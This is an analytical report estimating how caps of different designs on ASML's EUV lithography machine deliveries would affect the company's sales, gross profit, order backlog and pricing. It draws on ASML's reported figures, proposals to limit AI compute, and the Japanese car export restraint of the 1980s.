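# How a cap on EUV machine deliveries would affect ASML's revenue and the development of new lithography

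## How ASML earns its money and what a delivery cap would limit

ASML is a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the finest layers of advanced chips, including the processors and memory used to run large AI systems. Governments could therefore limit how fast the stock of AI chips grows by controlling ASML's deliveries, and some people who worry about AI want to restrict the company's sales.

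A delivery cap would be a binding limit on the number of new EUV machines that ASML may supply to all customers combined in a given period. No such cap is known to exist. Its cost to ASML would depend on how much of the company's income comes from new EUV machines and how many it could deliver without a cap.

### What the machines do

A chip consists of many layers, and a chip factory makes each of them in much the same cycle. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes the steps. The factory lays a material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the layer's pattern onto the film. The factory then bakes and develops the film to fix the pattern, etches away the excess material with gases, and strips off the remaining film. Finishing a wafer can take six months and hundreds of steps.

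The scanner works somewhat like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. It sends light through or off a mask, which carries the pattern at a larger scale, and focuses the reduced image on one small area of the wafer. It then shifts the wafer and prints the next area. How small the printed features can be follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

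CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the optics and the process. A shorter wavelength or a higher NA lets the machine print smaller features.

DUV immersion lithography, the older method for fine patterns, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the NA. EUV lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth as long. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma.

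DUV scanners, the older technology, still print most of the layers in microchips, and manufacturers use EUV for the critical ones. Chipmakers can also print finer patterns than an immersion DUV scanner can produce in one exposure by multi-patterning, which splits the pattern over several exposures. This takes more masks and more steps and lowers the yield, whereas EUV often needs only a single exposure.

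ASML sells two kinds of EUV machine. The low-NA machines, its NXE series, have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and are used in mass production today. The High-NA machines, its EXE series, have a numerical aperture of 0.55, and chipmakers are only now moving them from the lab towards mass production. By the formula, if k₁ stays the same, a High-NA machine can print features 40% smaller in each direction, or about 2.8 times as many in the same area. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject* gives a similar figure, a 2.9-fold gain in transistor density.

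The newer machine is slower, though. The current High-NA model exposes 175 wafers an hour. For the current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, ASML gives 220 in one place and 230 in another. Each pass through the machine counts as one wafer in these figures, so a wafer with ten EUV layers is counted ten times.

### Where the money came from in 2025

ASML had sales of €32.7bn in 2025. According to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report, €24.5bn came from selling systems and €8.2bn from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own (installed base sales). ASML booked sales of 48 EUV machines that year, 44 low-NA and four High-NA, and 279 DUV machines.

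EUV machines accounted for €11.6bn of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* and the newsletter chippub. This is consistent with the annual report, which shows that sales of low-NA machines rose by €2.6bn over 2024 and sales of High-NA machines by €0.7bn. Adding these increases to the 2024 figures in Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*, €7.86bn and €465m, gives €11.6bn.

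The table shows these amounts alongside the growth that ASML expected for 2026 when it reported its third-quarter results in October. Most figures in the last column are calculated by applying those growth rates to the 2025 figures. The installed base figure is the sum of the year's quarters, and the total is ASML's own forecast.

| Source of income | Sales in 2025 | Share of total | Growth expected in 2026 | Implied sales in 2026 |
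|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV systems | €11.6bn | 36% | over 45% | over €16.8bn |
| Other systems | €12.9bn | 39% | about 20% | about €15.4bn |
| Installed base sales | €8.2bn | 25% | about 50% | about €12.3bn |
| Total | €32.7bn | 100% | about 36% | €44–45bn |

EUV machines made up one in seven of the lithography machines that ASML sold in 2025 and brought in nearly half of its system sales, but almost two-thirds of the company's total revenue came from other sources. Immersion machines alone earned about €10.3bn, calculated as before by adding the change reported in the annual report to Stock Analysis's 2024 figure. Much of the DUV business comes from buyers that an EUV cap would not affect. The United States has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, yet Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* puts DUV-related exports to China at about a third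 of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML expects China's share of its total business to fall to around 20% in 2026.

The €11.6bn in EUV system revenue understates what ASML earns from EUV technology. In 2025 ASML upgraded many NXE:3800E machines after customers had received them, and it reports that this moved a substantial part of EUV system revenue into installed base sales. Part of the service income also comes from EUV machines delivered years ago, and would continue under a cap on new ones.

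Hindustan Times reports that ASML had built 340 EUV machines by mid-2026 and decommissioned 26, which leaves 314. These should last, since about 95% of all the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use.

Dividing sales by the number of machines gives rough average prices. In 2025, a low-NA machine brought in about €240m. An immersion machine brought in about €80m, assuming ASML sold about 130, the number it plans for 2026 and describes as level with the year before. People in the industry usually put the price of a High-NA machine at roughly twice that of a low-NA one, but the four that ASML booked in 2025 averaged only about €290m. These were early machines, all sent to customers' research sites, and four are too few to give a reliable price.

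ASML is very profitable. Of each €100 in sales in 2025, it kept about €53 after the direct cost of its products and services. Research and development took €14 (€4.7bn in total) and selling and administration €4, leaving an operating profit of about €35 (€11.3bn in total). ASML paid €8.5bn to its shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

### The forecast for 2026

ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast from €34–39bn at the start of the year to €43–45bn by July. On 14 October it narrowed the range to €44–45bn, with a gross margin of about 56%. In 2024 it had put its sales opportunity for 2030 at €44–60bn, so it now expects to reach the lower end of that range four years early.

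Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, gave the growth rates in the table in an interview released with the October results and reproduced in the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The rate for installed base sales can be checked against the quarterly figures. ASML earned €2.5bn, €2.8bn and €3.3bn from these sales in the first three quarters and expects €3.7bn in the fourth, which makes growth of 49 or 50%.

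EUV revenue is growing far more from selling more machines than from higher prices. ASML expects to ship about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, 48% more than the 44 it booked in 2025, and EUV revenue is expected to rise by nearly the same percentage. The number of machines is therefore a good guide to EUV system revenue for now, but it will be a less reliable one from 2027 because of new prices ASML has agreed with its main customers.

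### The limit that already exists

In 2026 the capacity of ASML's own factories and suppliers limited deliveries. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 low-NA EUV machines and around 130 immersion machines. It planned to increase both by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. This would raise low-NA capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028.

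Three months later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would not fully meet customers' demand in either year and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%, according to a statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Customers have told him that their own chip supply will trail demand until at least 2028. They are placing orders for that year, and some want to order for 2029 and even 2030.

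ASML's order book supports these statements, though the company has every reason to sound confident about demand. At the end of 2025, before the forecast rose, ASML had €38.8bn of unfilled orders, of which chippub attributes €25.5bn to EUV. The EUV orders were worth more than two years of EUV sales at the 2025 rate.

ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, and CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) gives 2029 as the date for its first phase. Until then, ASML has to get more output from its existing sites and suppliers. It also sells upgrades and faster models, which give customers more capacity without more machines.

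Customers already want more machines than ASML can build, so a legal cap would reduce deliveries only if it were below ASML's capacity. A limit of 65 low-NA machines a year would not have reduced deliveries in 2026, but it would reduce them by about 20 in 2027 and 45 in 2028 if ASML could otherwise carry out its July plan. A fixed cap would block more of the planned growth the longer demand exceeds supply.

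### Who has proposed what

Most existing and proposed restrictions limit who may buy the machines. The ban on EUV exports to China is one example. Another is the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026. Among other things, it would stop ASML from selling DUV machines to Chinese customers or servicing the ones they have.

Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a broader proposal in a 2026 opinion piece for the Dutch daily *de Volkskrant*. They would let ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make logic chips and memory on one site in Texas. Tom's Hardware reports that the project started with a $20bn commitment and could grow to $119bn. Terafab would need billions of dollars' worth of ASML's equipment,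 and by October CNA listed it among ASML's customers.

Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. He calls the two writers' concerns justified and agrees that AI is moving faster than democratic oversight. But he objects to an export ban because he thinks only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI.

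ASML's order book partly supports his objection. As long as demand exceeds supply, a machine that Terafab is barred from buying goes to the next customer in the queue. ASML loses little, and chipmakers receive as many scanners in total, though different companies get them. That may be enough for Maheshwari and Barten, who care about who controls the technology. But the test would not slow the overall growth of chip capacity unless it excluded so many buyers that the approved ones no longer wanted all the machines ASML could make.

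The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would let chip production continue under monitoring, with a production ban as the fallback. ASML could keep selling scanners under monitoring, but a ban would stop nearly all scanner sales because chipmakers that may not produce chips have no use for more machines.

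None of these proposals includes a figure for how many EUV machines ASML should deliver worldwide each year, and no government or research group is known to have published one. Any estimate of a delivery cap's effects therefore has to start from designs that nobody has yet put forward as policy.

### What a cap could count

The simplest cap is a freeze, which holds deliveries at the current rate. A cut lowers that rate, and a full stop ends deliveries of new machines. The table applies each to low-NA machines, assuming the cap takes effect at the start of 2027. It uses a 50% cut to represent cuts of any size.

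| Design | Low-NA machines in 2027 | Low-NA machines in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, ASML's July plan | about 85 | about 110 |
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | 65 | 65 |
| Cut to half the 2026 rate | about 33 | about 33 |
| Full stop | 0 | 0 |

The effect of a cap depends heavily on its base year. Freezing deliveries at the 2025 rate of 44 low-NA machines would cut them by about a third from the 2026 level. Negotiators would also have to settle when a machine counts as delivered, since ASML may ship it in one year and record the sale in the next.

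Even if deliveries stopped completely, the existing 314 machines would keep running. ASML could still service them and, unless the rules prohibited it, make them faster. A ban on servicing would be much harsher. It would also reduce ASML's installed base sales, and over time it would lower chip output rather than only slow its growth.

A limit also needs a unit of measurement. A unit cap counts machines, whatever their speed or generation. It is easy to verify, because EUV scanners are few and very large, and ASML says it knows where every one is. But a unit cap holds the exposure capacity added to chip production steady only while the machines stay the same. At 230 wafers an hour each, 65 machines add about 15,000 wafers an hour. ASML plans to introduce a model that reaches 260, and 65 of those would add about 16,900.

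A throughput cap closes that gap by counting the wafers per hour that new machines and upgrades add. Under a limit of 15,000 wafers per hour, ASML could deliver only 57 of the faster machines, and every upgrade to an older scanner would use up part of the allowance. Inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to check the speed of machines inside customers' factories. Even ASML's published figures for a single model differ by ten wafers an hour.

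Neither a unit cap nor a throughput cap suits High-NA machines well. Under a unit cap, each one takes the place of a low-NA machine, so a customer who wants to try the new technology gives up production capacity. A throughput cap would count a High-NA machine as about three-quarters of a low-NA one, because it exposes 175 wafers an hour, compared with 230. But on the most demanding layers, one High-NA exposure can replace two or three low-NA exposures, so the machine can do more work there than a three-quarters count reflects.

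Exempting High-NA machines would avoid both problems and let ASML sell any number of its newest generation. It would also weaken the cap, which is meant to hold back advanced chips. High-NA machines print the finest patterns, so once chipmakers adopt them for mass production, they could use them to make the most advanced chips outside the cap.

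## How much revenue different caps would remove

At 2026 prices, ASML would lose about €240m in sales for each EUV machine that a cap stopped it from delivering. A freeze at the 2026 rate of 65 low-NA machines a year would not reduce its current revenue, but by 2028 ASML would be earning €9–11bn a year less than its expansion plans could bring in. A ban on all EUV deliveries would remove about €17bn a year from the start.

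These estimates come from a simple model that uses ASML's reported figures:

sales = EUV machines × average price + other systems + installed base sales

The calculation keeps prices fixed and holds the last two terms at their 2026 level. Under a real cap, customers would bid for scarce machines and buy more of some other equipment and less of the rest. The results therefore show the revenue lost before anyone adjusts to the cap.

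### The average price of an EUV machine

ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about €241m each (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). In 2025 it booked 48 machines for €11.6bn, almost the same average price.

High-NA machines raise this average because they cost more. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives a price of around €350m for a High-NA machine and €170–200m for an ordinary EUV machine. The range for ordinary machines may reflect older models, as it does not fit ASML's accounts, which imply about €240m per low-NA machine in 2025. The High-NA price is more plausible. If one of the 17 machines was a High-NA machine at €350m, the other 16 averaged €234m. If two were, the other 15 averaged €227m.

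The distortion is small so far, but it will grow as ASML sells more High-NA machines. If ASML sold 65 low-NA machines at €240m and ten High-NA machines at €350m, the average would rise to about €255m although neither price had changed. Using that average to estimate the revenue lost to a cap on low-NA machines would overstate it by 6%.

The estimates below therefore use €240m for each low-NA machine and keep High-NA revenue separate. At that price, the 65 low-NA machines planned for 2026 would bring in €15.6bn. ASML expects EUV revenue of at least €16.8bn, which leaves about €1.2bn, roughly the revenue from three or four High-NA machines.

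### Four caps compared

The calculations start from 2026 revenue of €44.5bn, the middle of ASML's forecast, made up of €16.8bn from EUV machines, €15.4bn from other systems and €12.3bn from the installed base. The results so far fit this split. Europa Press' *ASML gana un 57% más hasta septiembre* (2026) gives sales of €21.2bn from systems and €8.5bn from services for the first nine months. Adding the middle of ASML's fourth-quarter forecast brings both to within €0.1bn of the figures used here.

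The comparison with 2028 depends on how one reads the second of ASML's two planned increases, which ASML (2026) described in July as "a further 30 percent capacity increase". Capacity would reach about 110 machines if the second increase is 30% of capacity after the first, or 104 if both are 30% of the 2026 figure. The first reading is more natural, but the table allows for both.

| Cap | Low-NA machines a year | ASML's yearly sales | Loss against 2026 | Loss against the 2028 plan |
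|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | 65 | €44.5bn | none | €9.4–10.8bn |
| Return to the 2025 rate | 44 | €39.5bn | €5.0bn (11%) | €14.4–15.8bn |
| Cut to half the 2026 rate | about 33 | €36.7bn | €7.8bn (18%) | €17.2–18.6bn |
| Full stop | 0 | €27.7bn | €16.8bn (38%) | €26.2–27.6bn |

In the first three cases, the cap covers only low-NA machines, and High-NA revenue stays at €1.2bn. The full stop ends deliveries of both types. A cap of 65 on all EUV machines would be slightly stricter than the freeze in the table, because ASML is delivering a few High-NA machines in 2026 in addition to 65 low-NA machines.

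ASML has grown so fast that even a severe cap would leave its revenue close to that of recent years. If a cap halved EUV deliveries in 2026, ASML would still sell more than the €32.7bn it sold in 2025. With no EUV deliveries, its sales would be slightly below the €28.3bn of 2024. The estimate for no deliveries is probably too high, because it assumes that chipmakers would keep buying as many of ASML's other machines even though they could no longer equip new factories with EUV.

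### The growth that a freeze would remove

A freeze would block about 20 low-NA machines in 2027 and about 45 in 2028. At €240m per machine, ASML would lose €4.7bn in sales in 2027 and €10.8bn in 2028.

In November 2024, ASML gave investors three scenarios for 2030, with EUV sales of €22bn in the low scenario, €26bn in the moderate one and €32bn in the high one. A freeze would hold EUV sales at about €16.8bn, about €5bn below the low scenario. Without a cap, ASML's current plans would take EUV sales to about €26–28bn in 2028, reaching the moderate scenario two years early.

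Under a freeze, ASML's total sales would still be about €44bn, the figure in its low scenario for 2030, because its other business has grown faster than it expected. Sales of other systems in 2026 are €15.4bn, already above the €15bn in the high scenario. Installed base sales are €12.3bn, above the €12bn in the moderate scenario.

The loss also depends on ASML's delivery plan, which keeps changing. In April, ASML expected to deliver at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, it expected to deliver 65 and about 85. Compared with the July plan, a cap set at the April forecast would have allowed five fewer machines a year, worth €1.2bn. For every ten machines that ASML could add to its July plan for 2028, the loss from any of the four caps would increase by €2.4bn a year.

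Higher sales of immersion machines could make up for part of the loss. ASML wants to expand its capacity for these at the same pace as for EUV machines, from about 130 in 2026 to as many as 220 in 2028. At roughly €80m each, the additional 90 machines would bring in about €7.2bn. That is more than ASML would lose, compared with 2026, if EUV deliveries returned to their 2025 rate, and nearly as much as it would lose if they were halved. But ASML would still need customers for the additional machines. Advanced factories use immersion and EUV machines side by side, so a shortage of EUV machines could reduce orders for both.

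### Service income from machines never installed

ASML would also lose the service and upgrade income from each machine it could not deliver. This loss would build up slowly, because existing machines would still bring in income and each year of the cap would add only that year's undelivered machines. ASML does not report how much of its service and upgrade income comes from EUV machines, so any estimate has to assume a share.

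If half of the total comes from EUV machines, the 314 machines in existence in mid-2026 bring in an average of about €13m each per year at the 2025 level of sales and about €20m at the 2026 level. Unusually strong upgrade sales raised the 2026 figure. The next table applies both figures to the machines that each cap would have blocked by the end of 2028, assuming the cap began in 2027 and capacity would otherwise have reached 110.

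| Cap | Machines missing by the end of 2028 | Installed base sales lost each year from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | about 64 | €0.8–1.3bn |
| Return to the 2025 rate | about 106 | €1.4–2.1bn |
| Cut to half the 2026 rate | about 129 | €1.7–2.5bn |
| Full stop | about 194 | €2.5–3.8bn |

These amounts are in addition to the lost machine sales, and they would grow every year the cap stayed in place. If EUV machines account for less than half of installed base sales, the amounts would be proportionally smaller.

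Lithography machines last for decades, so the service revenue lost from one missing machine can eventually exceed the machine's price. At €13–20m a year, the loss would reach €240m after 12 to 18 years, without discounting future revenue. Lifting the cap would not restore this revenue immediately, because ASML would first have to build and install the missing machines, and its factories could not deliver several years' worth at once.

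### Why profit would fall faster than sales

ASML expects to keep about 56% of its 2026 sales as gross profit, which is what remains after direct costs. A cap would reduce gross profit by more than 56% of the lost sales if some factory costs continue when output falls.

A low-NA machine sells for €240m and, at the average margin, costs about €106m to make. If ASML can avoid the whole cost by not building the machine, it loses €134m in gross profit. But some of the €106m pays for clean rooms, equipment and permanent staff, which ASML would still have to pay for. If a fifth of the cost is fixed in this way, ASML saves only about €84m and loses €156m, or 65% of the price. If a third is fixed, it loses €170m, or 71%.

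ASML's recent growth suggests a figure near the middle of this range. According to its annual report, system sales rose by €2.7bn in 2025, while the cost of those sales rose by only €1.0bn. Each additional euro of sales added 64 cents of gross profit, compared with an average margin on systems of 53%. ASML's forecast for 2026 implies about €11.8bn more in total sales and €7.7bn more in gross profit, or 65 cents per euro.

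Fixed costs explain only part of that. In the October interview, *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, Dassen attributed the improved margin partly to higher volume and better coverage of fixed costs, but also to the product mix and the profitable upgrade business. A fall in output would not necessarily reverse the gains from product mix and upgrades. A range of 56% to 71% of lost sales seems reasonable and gives the following results.

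| Cap | Gross profit lost against 2026 | Gross profit lost against the 2028 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | none | €5.2–7.6bn |
| Return to the 2025 rate | €2.8–3.6bn | €8.1–11.2bn |
| Cut to half the 2026 rate | €4.4–5.5bn | €9.6–13.1bn |
| Full stop | €9.4–11.9bn | €14.6–19.5bn |

Low-NA machines may also be more profitable than ASML's average product. The annual report attributes part of the 2025 rise in gross margin to a favourable mix of NXE machines, while High-NA machines lowered the margin. A cap on low-NA machines alone could therefore cost ASML more than the lower end of each range suggests.

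The costs ASML could avoid would depend on when the cap took effect. In July it was trying to meet demand at its existing sites without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Additional machines built that way add little to fixed costs, so losing them would reduce profit by more than the average margin suggests. ASML could scale back its new site in Eindhoven if governments announced a cap early in construction, but if they waited until 2029, it might be left with an expensive building it did not need. Over several years ASML could also reduce its workforce and close production lines, which would bring the lost profit per machine closer to the average margin.

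ASML would probably stay profitable even if EUV deliveries stopped entirely. It would keep €13.0–15.5bn of the €24.9bn in gross profit it expects for 2026, more than the €6.0bn it spent on research, selling and administration in 2025. This comparison leaves out one-off costs, such as redundancy payments and parts ordered for machines that ASML could no longer sell.

### Orders that ASML could not deliver

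Customers have already ordered many of the additional machines that a freeze would block. In July, ASML said that orders nearly covered its planned low-NA output for 2027 and that it had received a significant number for 2028. A freeze from January 2027 would therefore delay about 20 machines already ordered for that year. If ASML delivered them in 2028, they would use up almost a third of that year's allowance and delay other orders.

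A cap would also affect some of the €38.8bn order backlog from the end of 2025. In its January results release, ASML (2026) defined this backlog as the value of all system orders with written authorisation that it had not yet recorded as sales. It does not include service contracts. The release does not divide the total by type of machine, so the €25.5bn figure for EUV comes from chippub. That figure is plausible, given that ASML booked €7.4bn of new EUV orders in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone.

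At the average price, €25.5bn pays for about 106 EUV machines. ASML would need a little over a year and a half to deliver them at 65 a year, almost two and a half years at the 2025 rate and more than three years at half the 2026 rate. ASML would have delivered many of these machines by the time a cap could begin, but new orders have more than replaced them. According to Europa Press, Fouquet said in October that order volume had risen every quarter that year.

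If a cap lasted two years and ASML then caught up, it could recover much of the delayed revenue, provided that customers still wanted the machines. Under a permanent cap, delivering a delayed machine would push back a later one, so ASML would never make up the lost sales. If deliveries stopped permanently, ASML could never fill its remaining EUV orders.

Some of these customers have already paid. The data page *ASML Holding N.V. financials* lists €16.0bn of current contract liabilities for 2025, up from €12.6bn a year earlier. Contract liabilities are mostly money that a company has received for goods or services it still has to provide. They can include prepaid services and unfinished work on delivered machines, so not all of the €16.0bn is deposits for new machines.

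A full stop to EUV deliveries could force ASML to refund part of that money. Chippub's figure implies that EUV makes up about two-thirds of the backlog. If its share of contract liabilities were the same, ASML would hold roughly €10.5bn for EUV machines. At the end of June 2026 it had €7.6bn in cash and short-term investments, so it might have to borrow if every EUV customer demanded its money back at once. It could also suspend the share buyback programme it announced in January, which allows it to spend up to €12bn by the end of 2028.

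ASML might have to refund customers or pay them damages, depending on its contracts and the law that imposed the cap. It already warns investors that export controls could stop it from shipping systems that customers have ordered. In April its management said the 2026 sales forecast, then €36–40bn, allowed for possible export-control outcomes, according to MarketBeat. But returning to the 2025 rate of EUV deliveries would remove €5.0bn of revenue, more than the €4bn width of that range, which also had to cover ordinary business risks.

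### Why the China ban cost ASML so little

The ban on EUV exports to China is the closest real case to a cap on deliveries, and ASML's sales kept rising under it. In 2025, total sales grew by 16% and EUV revenue by 39%.

A calculation like the one above would have overestimated the effect of this ban, because it would have multiplied the number of machines that Chinese chipmakers wanted by the average price and counted the total as lost. Dassen has argued that production blocked in one country moves to others. If a Chinese factory cannot make an advanced chip, the company that wants the chip can order it from a manufacturer in Taiwan or South Korea, which then needs more capacity and buys the scanner instead.

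Chinese chipmakers also remained large customers for older machines. Tom's Hardware reports that China bought 41% of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, whereas Finviz gives the 33% as a share of the value of system sales. If Finviz is right, China bought about €8.1bn worth of systems in 2025, none of them EUV. ASML expects China to account for 20% of its total sales in 2026, which would be about €8.9bn. That figure includes services, so the two amounts are not fully comparable, but they suggest that China's share is falling because sales to other countries are growing faster.

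ASML's growth suggests that a company can lose access to a large market and keep growing when buyers elsewhere take over the production. It doesn't prove that the ban cost ASML no revenue, because the AI boom raised demand for EUV machines in the same years, and ASML might have sold even more with access to China. The ban also came before ASML had built up EUV sales to Chinese chipmakers that it could lose.

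A global cap would prevent ASML from replacing lost sales in one country with sales elsewhere. Suppose ASML can deliver 85 machines in 2027 and Chinese companies would have bought ten of them. Under the export ban, customers elsewhere can buy those ten, and ASML still sells 85. Under a global freeze at 65, chip production can still move between countries, but ASML can deliver only 65 machines in total. A Taiwanese chipmaker that wins additional business can get another machine only if another customer gets one fewer.

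A global cap would limit EUV sales to the customers that the ban left ASML free to serve. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States accounted for 59% of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to Finviz. If China's third of system sales included no EUV machines, EUV made up about 70% of system sales everywhere else.

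## How prices, upgrades and the product mix would respond

A cap would make EUV machines scarcer, so ASML could charge more for each one it delivered. Customers would also want faster machines and more upgrades, because both add capacity without increasing the number of machines delivered. These responses could make up for most of the revenue lost relative to 2026 if deliveries returned to their 2025 rate, but only about a third if deliveries were halved.

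### Who would collect the scarcity rent

Suppose a cap allows 44 low-NA machines a year, and chipmakers would pay €350m for a machine that ASML now sells for €240m. The extra €110m is a scarcity rent, a profit that exists only because the cap holds supply below demand. Across 44 machines, it totals €4.8bn a year.

If ASML can set its prices freely, it can charge €350m per machine and keep the whole amount. That would almost make up for the €5.0bn in sales it would lose at fixed prices.

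If a government auctions delivery permits to chipmakers, they will bid up to €110m for each permit and pay ASML €240m for the machine. The government then collects the €4.8bn, which it could spend on lithography research. But ASML could take this money itself by raising its price to €350m, since nobody would then pay for a permit. In *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, Kala Krishna (1990) found that auctions of import quotas can raise little or nothing when a monopolist supplies the good. To collect the money, the government would also have to control ASML's prices or charge the company a fixed fee per machine.

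If the government gives the permits to chipmakers, they and ASML would have to bargain over the €110m, because each sale requires both a machine and a permit. A chipmaker whose contract already fixes the price would keep the full amount. If the rules let companies trade permits, it could also sell its permit to a rival.

Chipmakers would also profit from the 314 EUV machines they already own, because a cap that limited the supply of advanced chips would raise the price of all the chips those machines print.

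### How far prices would have to rise

The table shows what ASML would have to charge for a low-NA machine to keep its income from these machines at the 2026 level, or to match what its 2028 plan would bring in at today's price. If deliveries stopped completely, no price could make up the lost income.

| Low-NA machines a year | Price that keeps 2026 revenue | Price that keeps 2026 gross profit | Price that matches 2028 plan revenue |
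|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | €240m | €240m | €406m |
| 44 | €355m | €304–321m | €600m |
| about 33 | €480m | €374–410m | €812m |

ASML would need a smaller price increase to maintain its gross profit than to maintain its revenue, because it saves most of the cost of the machines it doesn't build. The ranges assume that between zero and a third of that cost is fixed. The last column assumes planned deliveries of 110 machines. With 104, its prices would be about 5% lower.

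Chipmakers as a group could afford to pay more per machine. Buying 33 machines at €480m each would cost them about as much as the 65 they are buying in 2026.

The effect on the cost of a chip would also be small. If a scanner exposes 230 wafers an hour and runs 60% of the time, it makes about 12 million exposures in ten years. Doubling its price from €240m to €480m would then add €20 to each exposure, or €400 to a wafer with 20 EUV layers. That is less than 3% of the price of a finished wafer that sells for €15,000. Writing the machine off over five years would double the added cost, and interest would raise it further, but a maker of scarce AI processors could still pay it.

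Memory makers would probably stop buying EUV machines sooner. They have been replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because EUV costs less, as Fouquet told investors in July. At €480m that saving would shrink or disappear on some layers, and they could go back to immersion machines. Memory makers accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, so they could limit how far prices rise. ASML would recover some of the lost income because it also sells immersion machines.

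There seems to be no public estimate of how many EUV machines customers would order at €355m or €480m. Revenue would fall unless each 10% cut in deliveries raised the price ASML could charge by at least 11%.

### What customers have accepted so far

ASML negotiated new prices with its main customers during 2026, when it already had more demand than it could meet. Dassen said in October that these talks were complete (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*). He expects the new prices to have some effect on results in 2027 and their full effect from 2028. ASML has not said how large the increases are.

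ASML bases its prices on what a machine is worth to the customer, not on what it costs to build. On the July call, Dassen said that in practice prices have closely followed throughput (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Customers paid for extra speed and got better image quality and more precise alignment between layers largely for free.

Hartware's *TSMC fürchtet Milliardenkosten aufgrund teurerer ASML-Anlagen* (2026) gives figures that fit this account. Early low-NA models cost €100–120m and exposed 160–170 wafers an hour. Current ones start at about €170m, and the fastest exposes 260 wafers an hour. Compared with the midpoints of the early ranges, the price rose by about 55% and throughput by about 58%. These figures show the trend better than the current average price of about €240m.

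In July, Dassen said the shortage gave ASML a chance to capture a larger share of the value its machines create. When an analyst asked whether this could raise the price of an unchanged machine, Dassen replied that the improvement would show over time.

TSMC was reluctant to accept higher prices, while several Chinese customers agreed to pay about 10% more for DUV machines, according to The Information, cited in Boursorama's *ASML voit un potentiel de hausse des prix pour ses équipements*. TSMC has reason to resist, because it already operates the world's largest fleet of low-NA machines and needs dozens more. Hartware reports that even moderate increases could cost TSMC several billion euros. A 10% rise on 50 machines would cost €1.2bn, so a cost of several billion would require a larger increase or more machines.

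Samsung and SK Hynix have accepted a 10% rise in the price of spare parts for EUV and DUV machines from January 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *ASML alza del 10% i ricambi EUV*, which quotes an unnamed industry source on ASML's motives. A 10% rise across all service and upgrade income would bring in about €1.2bn a year, but spare parts are only part of that income. Higher parts prices would still let ASML collect some of the scarcity rent without delivering new machines.

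Price increases of 10% are far below the 48% that would keep revenue at its 2026 level if deliveries fell to 44 machines. Customers might accept larger increases, however. Chipmakers are trying to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030, which suggests that ASML charges less than they would pay. ASML has two reasons to limit its prices, and both would still apply under a cap. It needs the same few companies to adopt High-NA, and EU competition law forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair prices.

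Existing contracts would delay any further price increase. Hartware expected larger price changes to affect only deliveries from late 2028 or later, because ASML has already sold so much of its output for 2027 and 2028. ASML's October statement shows that some of the new prices will take effect earlier, but a cap starting in January 2027 would still first affect machines whose prices ASML and its customers had already agreed. Unless ASML reopened those contracts, the chipmakers that received the machines would collect most of the rent.

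### What happened when Japan limited its car exports

In 1981, under pressure from the United States, Japan agreed to limit its car exports there to 1.68 million a year, about 8% fewer than in 1980. It raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. Japan's trade ministry divided the total among the carmakers, so they held the permits and could keep the extra profit from charging more for a limited supply.

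A cap on the number of units encourages sellers to offer more expensive goods, because a cheap unit uses up as much of the quota as an expensive one. The same would be true of EUV machines. A High-NA machine costs about €350m, 46% more than a low-NA machine at €240m. If the right to take delivery of either were worth €110m, the full cost would be €460m for High-NA and €350m for low-NA, a difference of only 31%.

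Robert Feenstra (1988) tested this effect in *Quality Change under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*. He compared Japanese cars, which were limited in number, with small Japanese trucks, which instead faced a tariff that the United States had raised to 25%. A percentage tariff raises the prices of cheap and expensive models in the same proportion, so it doesn't give sellers a similar reason to upgrade. Feenstra estimated what buyers paid for features such as weight and engine power, and used those values to measure changes in quality. Quality rose much more for the cars than for the trucks.

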